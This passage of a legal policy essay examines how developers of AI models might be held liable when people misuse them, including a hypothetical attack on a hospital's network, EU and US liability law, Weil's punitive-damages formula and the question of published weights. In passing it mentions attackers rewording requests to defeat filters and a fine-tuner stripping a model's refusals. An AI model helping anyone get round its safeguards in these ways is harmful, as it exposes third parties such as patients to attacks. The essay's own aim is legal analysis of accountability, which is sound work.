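The woman whose former partner allegedly used ChatGPT to stalk her has a more promising theory, negligent entrustment, which Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) lists as her first claim. This rule makes a person liable for lending a car to someone they know is drunk, even if they didn't want an accident. She can argue that OpenAI entrusted ChatGPT to a dangerous man when a reviewer restored his account. The rule would help the hospital only if the company had reason to distrust the stranger before the attack.

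### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a point that is disputed in the United States. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. The new directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

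A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability it has to keep learning or acquire new features after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A company therefore can't defend itself merely by showing that it didn't intend the behaviour.

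Deliberate crime fits less easily within foreseeable use, which the preamble extends to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. An attack on a hospital is foreseeable but unreasonable, and a kitchen knife is not defective merely because someone can stab people with it. A claimant would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect safeguards on a powerful model. If a court agreed, the attacker's role would not reduce the developer's liability to the victims.

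Two other provisions help claimants. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. Some of the AI Act's rules might count as such requirements.

A developer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence depends on what was generally known, not on what the company itself knew. In the version of the hospital case where the company never found out what its model could do, the defence would fail if standard tests would have revealed that capability.

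Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, excluding any used only for professional purposes. The patients could therefore sue over their injuries, but the hospital would have to use national law to recover its own losses, usually by proving fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

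## What would replace the purpose test, and what would be lost?

Most proposals to replace the purpose test would make a developer liable for careless design, and the most demanding would make it pay for some harm even if it had been careful. Either approach would suit the hospital's claim better than a design-purpose test does. But developers would find it harder to know before release what they might owe, and lawful users would face higher prices and more refused requests. Companies that publish their models' weights have the most to lose, because they can't monitor or stop the people who use those models.

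### Programs without intentions

If liability depends on intention, the law may excuse harm done through a program that has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, conclude that the law should judge AI by objective standards, which don't depend on anyone's actual state of mind. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the law could instead require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program.

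They justify this by arguing that the law looks into people's minds mainly to protect their liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man had some awareness that others could take his online messages as threats, because people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of a mistake. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself for fear of a lawsuit.

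In the hospital case, Ayres and Balkin would have the court examine how the company chose its training data, tested the model, filtered requests and responded to new threats. They would also hold the company responsible for foreseeable misuse.

But the *Cox* majority asked what the provider intended, and a company's managers have intentions even if its model doesn't, so a program's lack of intentions doesn't explain why *Cox* is wrong. That argument is much stronger when a program takes over something a person used to do, such as writing a statement that turns out to be defamatory. Fear of lawsuits can also stop managers from releasing something useful. A better ground for the rule is probably that selling a product deserves less protection than speaking one's mind.

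Some scholars would keep a test based on intention but look for the intention in the AI. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, draw on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in a goal and developed their own strategies. They propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. Using these factors, a court might treat the model's search for a way into the hospital's network as intentional. It would still have to explain why that intention should be attributed to the company, even though the stranger supplied the goal.

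### What the company could have built instead

*Legal Realism in Action* (Menell and Nimmer, 2007) would replace the Betamax rule with product liability's reasonable-alternative-design test. A copyright owner would have to prove that an alternative design was feasible when the maker sold the product, and that it would not have cost too much or spoiled the product's lawful uses.

They think Sony would still have won. Removing the remote control or the fast-forward button would have made time-shifting worse while doing little to stop people from building tape libraries. Blocking only the programmes whose owners objected would have required cooperation across the industry, and viewers might have found ways around it.

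Their design test and the Betamax rule lead to different results in an example they quote from the law professor Randal Picker. A product creates $10 million of lawful benefits and $100 of harm, and a $5 design change would remove the harm without reducing the benefits. The maker should spend the $5 under the design test, but can ignore the change under the Betamax rule because the product has so many lawful uses.

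In 2007, Menell and Nimmer argued that their test would change little in practice, because they had found only one reported decision that used the Betamax rule to protect a technology company from indirect liability, and Congress had since undone that decision. Their argument is now out of date, since Cox won in 2026 partly because the internet has lawful uses.

The law professor Oren Bracha argues for a similar rule on different grounds. In his contribution to Issues in Science and Technology's *AI and Copyright Law*, he objects to making developers liable for every infringing output, because they receive only part of the value that users get from a model and would therefore block too much. He also objects to requiring developers only to respond to notices, because that ignores the choices they make before anyone complains.

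Suppose a filter would prevent $6 million of harm a year but would also block lawful requests worth $10 million to users. The developer earns $2 million from those requests. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would install the filter, saving $6 million and losing $2 million, even though the filter would do more harm than good. Bracha would apply a negligence standard, which requires only reasonable design precautions, so the developer could leave this filter out. If the lawful requests were worth only $3 million to users, it would have to install the filter or risk liability.

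Anderson (2025) would also replace the Betamax rule with a test of reasonable alternatives, but one that covers how a model is developed as well as its finished design. This matters for a hosted model because the developer can keep changing it after users find a way around its safeguards.

These three proposals concern copyright, so they would help Disney or a newspaper more than the hospital, which can already sue for negligence. American courts are also unlikely to adopt them on their own. In November 2025, a judge hearing publishers' claims against the AI company Cohere could still treat negligence as a possible, though difficult, basis for contributory infringement (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Reflections on Judge McMahon's Denial of Partial Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). *Cox* ruled that out four months later, so Congress would now have to change the law.

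### Liability without fault

A negligence rule would leave a gap where a model is dangerous even with the best available safeguards, because the only effective precaution may be not to release it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current negligence law does not treat withholding a model as a reasonable precaution. If so, victims of an attack that used the model could sue only the attacker.

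Weil would make developers strictly liable for certain harms from advanced AI, meaning they would be liable without proof of carelessness. The law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and create a highly significant risk "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". Weil's *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger.

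The stranger's crime would not necessarily defeat such a claim. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives near Anchorage and damaged buildings about two miles away. Alaska's highest court ruled that the companies responsible for the explosives were strictly liable. A court that treated a powerful model like a store of explosives could hold the company in the hospital case liable in all four versions, even the one where the company never knew what its model could do. But a judge might well decide that offering a general-purpose model to millions of people is too ordinary for strict liability.

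Strict liability still would not cover a catastrophe that bankrupted the company or destroyed the courts. Weil's answer is to charge for that risk in advance, by adding punitive damages when a model causes a smaller, related harm. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives this formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

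- *N* is the expected harm too large to compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known at the time.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *CT* is the total compensable loss expected from the developer's conduct.
- *EP* measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving one halves the other, *EP* is 1. If halving the injury reduces the catastrophic risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2.
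- *EA* is the average of that measure across all the compensable injuries.

Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is $100 million. The model's expected compensable harm is $50 million, and the hospital suffers a tenth of that, $5 million. The average, *EA*, is 0.5.

| How closely the attack is related to the catastrophe | *EP* | Punitive damages | Total with compensation |
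|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly | 0.1 | $2 million | $7 million |
| About average | 0.5 | $10 million | $15 million |
| Strongly | 1.0 | $20 million | $25 million |

This formula gives the developer a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the developer halved the ordinary attacks without making a catastrophe less likely, it would save $25 million in compensation but could still expect to pay $100 million in punitive damages across all the cases. It could lower the punitive damages only by reducing *N*.

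The main difficulty is estimating *N*. Suppose an expert testifies that a release carried a one in a million chance of human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure U.S. regulators use, *N* would be $80 billion. If another expert put the chance at one in a billion, *N* would be $80 million. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil replies that juries need not be precise, because companies will expect to pay about the right amount as long as juries' errors are not biased in one direction. That reasoning is sound for a company facing hundreds of claims, but a thousandfold error in a single case could bankrupt it.

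Courts would also have to change the law. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on disasters that didn't happen. The Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed the plaintiff's compensation. In the table, the punitive damages are at most four times the hospital's loss, which a court might accept. With *N* at $80 billion and an average relationship between the attack and the catastrophe, they would be 1,600 times the hospital's loss. Weil therefore thinks legislation is more likely to succeed than a lawsuit.

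Weil concedes that his scheme would work poorly if catastrophes came without smaller accidents first, because no one could sue in time. He would also require companies to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increased. An insurer could then prevent a release by refusing to cover it. But he estimated in 2024 that policies tended to cover no more than about $10 billion.

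A related proposal would make leading developers jointly cover damages that one of them could not pay. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power and AI revenue, much as American banks pay for deposit insurance (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The arrangement would make more money available after a very large disaster, but the hospital's loss would probably be too small to trigger it.

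Other scholars would give tort law a smaller role. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence liability, with qualifications, for companies that develop and release these models. With two co-authors, he has also argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government regulates frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because liability doesn't require officials to know which precautions work. Companies would have to work that out, and they employ most of the people able to do so.

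### Bills in Congress and the states

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. People could sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A company that deploys an AI system could also be liable if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but a plaintiff alleging defective design would still have to show what was wrong with the design.

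Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers whose models help doctors, lawyers and other professionals serve their clients. A developer would be immune from civil liability for the model's errors if it published a description of the model, its design instructions and its known limitations, and kept that information up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. If a doctor followed a model's mistaken advice about a dose, the patient would therefore have to sue the doctor. The bill wouldn't protect the developer from a hospital's claim if the person who used the model wasn't a professional serving a client.

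Neither bill is known to have passed the Senate by early December 2026, and both face the same January deadline as the NO FAKES Act. An earlier bill, proposed by Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner in December 2023, came closer to Ayres and Balkin's approach. It would have removed the need to prove intent when AI was used to break securities law, unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

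Texas still bases liability on intent. Its Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the aim of encouraging crime or self-harm, among other things. A developer is not liable under the Act merely because someone else misused its system. California has moved slightly away from that approach. Since January 2026, its AB 316 has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute foreseeability and causation.

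Two other state bills are not known to have become law in any version. Rhode Island's S 358, from Senator Victoria Gu, would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the model. It mainly targeted conduct the user had not intended, so it might not have covered an attack the stranger directed. California's SB 813, from Senator Jerry McNerney, would originally have given a developer a defence against injury claims if an approved private body had certified its model.

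The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have addressed the hospital's problem with causation. The European Commission introduced the proposal in September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claimant would still have had to prove that the developer was at fault. But if that fault was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI did, a court could have presumed that it had, unless the developer proved otherwise. For most AI systems, the presumption would have applied only where causation was excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. That could have mattered for a filter that stops half of all attacks, since an even chance is not enough to prove causation under the ordinary American rule.

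### The case for keeping purpose

The best reason to keep the purpose test is that other tests would burden lawful users because of what criminals do. In *Reducing Digital Copyright Infringement Without Restricting Innovation*, Lemley and Reese (2004) understood why copyright owners preferred suing Napster to suing millions of its users, but objected that such lawsuits lump lawful and unlawful conduct together and discourage innovation. Stopping a tool affects everyone who uses it, even though users who break the law can be stopped individually.

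Landes and Lichtman (2003), in *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement*, ask whether a company that makes photocopiers should compensate authors for unauthorised copies. If it had to, it would presumably charge more for every machine, including those in offices that copy only their own letters. An AI developer liable for harmful uses would presumably raise its prices for everyone too. In the earlier hypothetical, people use a model a billion times a year and 90,000 of those uses are harmful. If each harmful use caused a $1,000 loss, full liability would add an average of 9 cents to the cost of each use. If each caused a $100,000 loss, it would add $9, and many people would stop using the model for harmless tasks such as summarising a lease.

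The cost of liability is not a decisive objection by itself, because without liability the hospital and its patients bear the losses instead of the developer. Landes and Lichtman's economic approach is therefore to compare the costs and benefits of indirect liability with those of the alternatives. In copyright, one alternative is to make it cheaper to pursue infringers, as Lemley and Reese proposed for file sharing. That is much less useful to a hospital whose attacker used a false name and may live in another country.

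The purpose test also gives developers a fairly clear rule. Before releasing a model, a company can check that the model has lawful uses and that its marketing doesn't encourage crime, but it can't easily predict what a jury will think of its filters three years later. In *Grokster*, the Business Software Alliance told the Supreme Court that technology companies had relied on the Betamax rule while investing billions of dollars in research. A small company may be unable to afford a trial over whether its design was reasonable, even if it would win.

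However, a clear line also lets companies work out how to avoid liability without preventing harm. Menell and Nimmer quote a 2003 guide for developers of file-sharing software by a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He asked developers whether they could "plausibly deny" what their users were doing, warned that they might learn too much from user reports, and suggested leaving some functions to other companies. This was sensible legal advice, but it would be troubling if the developer of a powerful model followed it.

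Another reason to keep the purpose test is that courts are bad at redesigning new technology. Reese (2005), in *The Problems of Judging Young Technologies*, points out that lawsuits usually arrive when the infringement is already visible but many of the technology's benefits are not. Even inventors misjudge how people will use their inventions. Thomas Edison wanted people to use the phonograph for dictation and other business purposes rather than amusement, and radio's early developers were thinking of messages between ships and the shore.

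The video recorder is Reese's best example. Hollywood tried to stop it, but home video later brought the major studios more money than cinemas did and provided 62% of their U.S. income in 2002. People had bought the machines largely to record television. If a court had made Sony sell a machine that could only play tapes, far fewer people might have bought one, and the studios might have lost that market.

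This is a strong argument against banning a new technology, but a weaker one against requiring a particular safeguard. The hospital's lawyers would compare the same model with and without a filter, so they wouldn't have to estimate the value of everything the model might one day do. The filter might still block uses that nobody has discovered yet, which is a good reason to make the plaintiff prove that the filter was worth having. Another difference is that the studios eventually profited from the machine they had fought, while an injured patient might gain nothing from the model's future uses.

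### Published weights

The case for a purpose test is strongest for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because the test lets it meet its obligations on the day of release. Under strict liability, the developer would remain responsible for years for what strangers did with the model, perhaps without earning anything from the downloads.

Weil's proposal would potentially let victims sue the original developer, a company that fine-tuned the model and a company that deployed it. In many states, a plaintiff can collect the full amount from any one of them. If a bankrupt fine-tuner had removed the model's refusals, the original developer might have to pay the fine-tuner's share as well as its own. A large company might respond by keeping its weights private, and a university might stop publishing models altogether.

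If developers only hosted their models, the public would lose free software whose weights researchers can study directly and people can adapt without the developer's permission. The hospital itself might prefer a model with published weights, because it could analyse patients' records without sending them to another company. A reasonable-alternative-design test should count these benefits. A court that simply treated hosting as the safer alternative would in effect ban publication.

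Still, shielding every publisher from liability would reward developers for giving up control of their models. Anderson adds that users may lose useful updates if a developer avoids an ongoing relationship with them.

Negligence is a possible compromise because it can take account of the precautions a publisher could have taken before release, such as testing the model, removing some dangerous training material, or sharing the model first with people who defend networks. Those steps might be all that reasonable care requires for a small model that adds little to what attackers already have. But if a model can take over a company's network unaided, a court might conclude that no precaution was enough and that publishing it was negligent. This would restrict open release, but the restriction would depend on how dangerous the particular model is.

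### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether safeguards work well enough, and block few enough lawful requests, to justify requiring them. A developer could test a filter on requests from attackers and from security consultants. If the filter blocked most of the attackers' requests and few of the consultants', the design test would be easy to apply. If attackers could defeat it by rewording their requests, there might be no reasonable alternative design, and the hospital would need strict liability to win.

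Experience with copyright filters is only a partial guide to other harms, because rights holders can choose to earn money from an unauthorized use, an option a hospital doesn't have when someone attacks its network. The law professor Matthew Sag expects AI filters to block some lawful expression but thinks developers need them anyway. He points to YouTube's Content ID system, which finds copyrighted material in uploaded videos. YouTube has paid rights holders more than $12 billion through the system, and in over 90% of claims they chose to earn money from the video instead of blocking it.

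Insurers may also be unable to price the risk, because they have little history of large AI losses and the models change quickly. If they could tell safer developers from more dangerous ones, compulsory insurance would reward caution. If they couldn't, they might refuse to cover anybody, and the requirement would become a ban. A legislature could learn more by first requiring a modest amount of cover and seeing what insurers charged.

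Better evidence would not settle who should bear a loss when the developer has been careful and the attacker cannot be found. Negligence leaves the loss with the hospital, while strict liability moves it to the developer, which can spread it among its customers, nearly all of whom did nothing wrong. Which rule people prefer depends on whether they think those who benefit from a risky product should pay for its accidents or only wrongdoers should.

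People also disagree about how much the freedom to publish software is worth, and how much to spend today on avoiding a very unlikely catastrophe. Neither question has a technical answer. But a legislature could apply different standards to different legal consequences. It could require proof of intent before sending anyone to prison, because a criminal conviction condemns a person, but only proof of carelessness before ordering a company to pay the hospital's bills.
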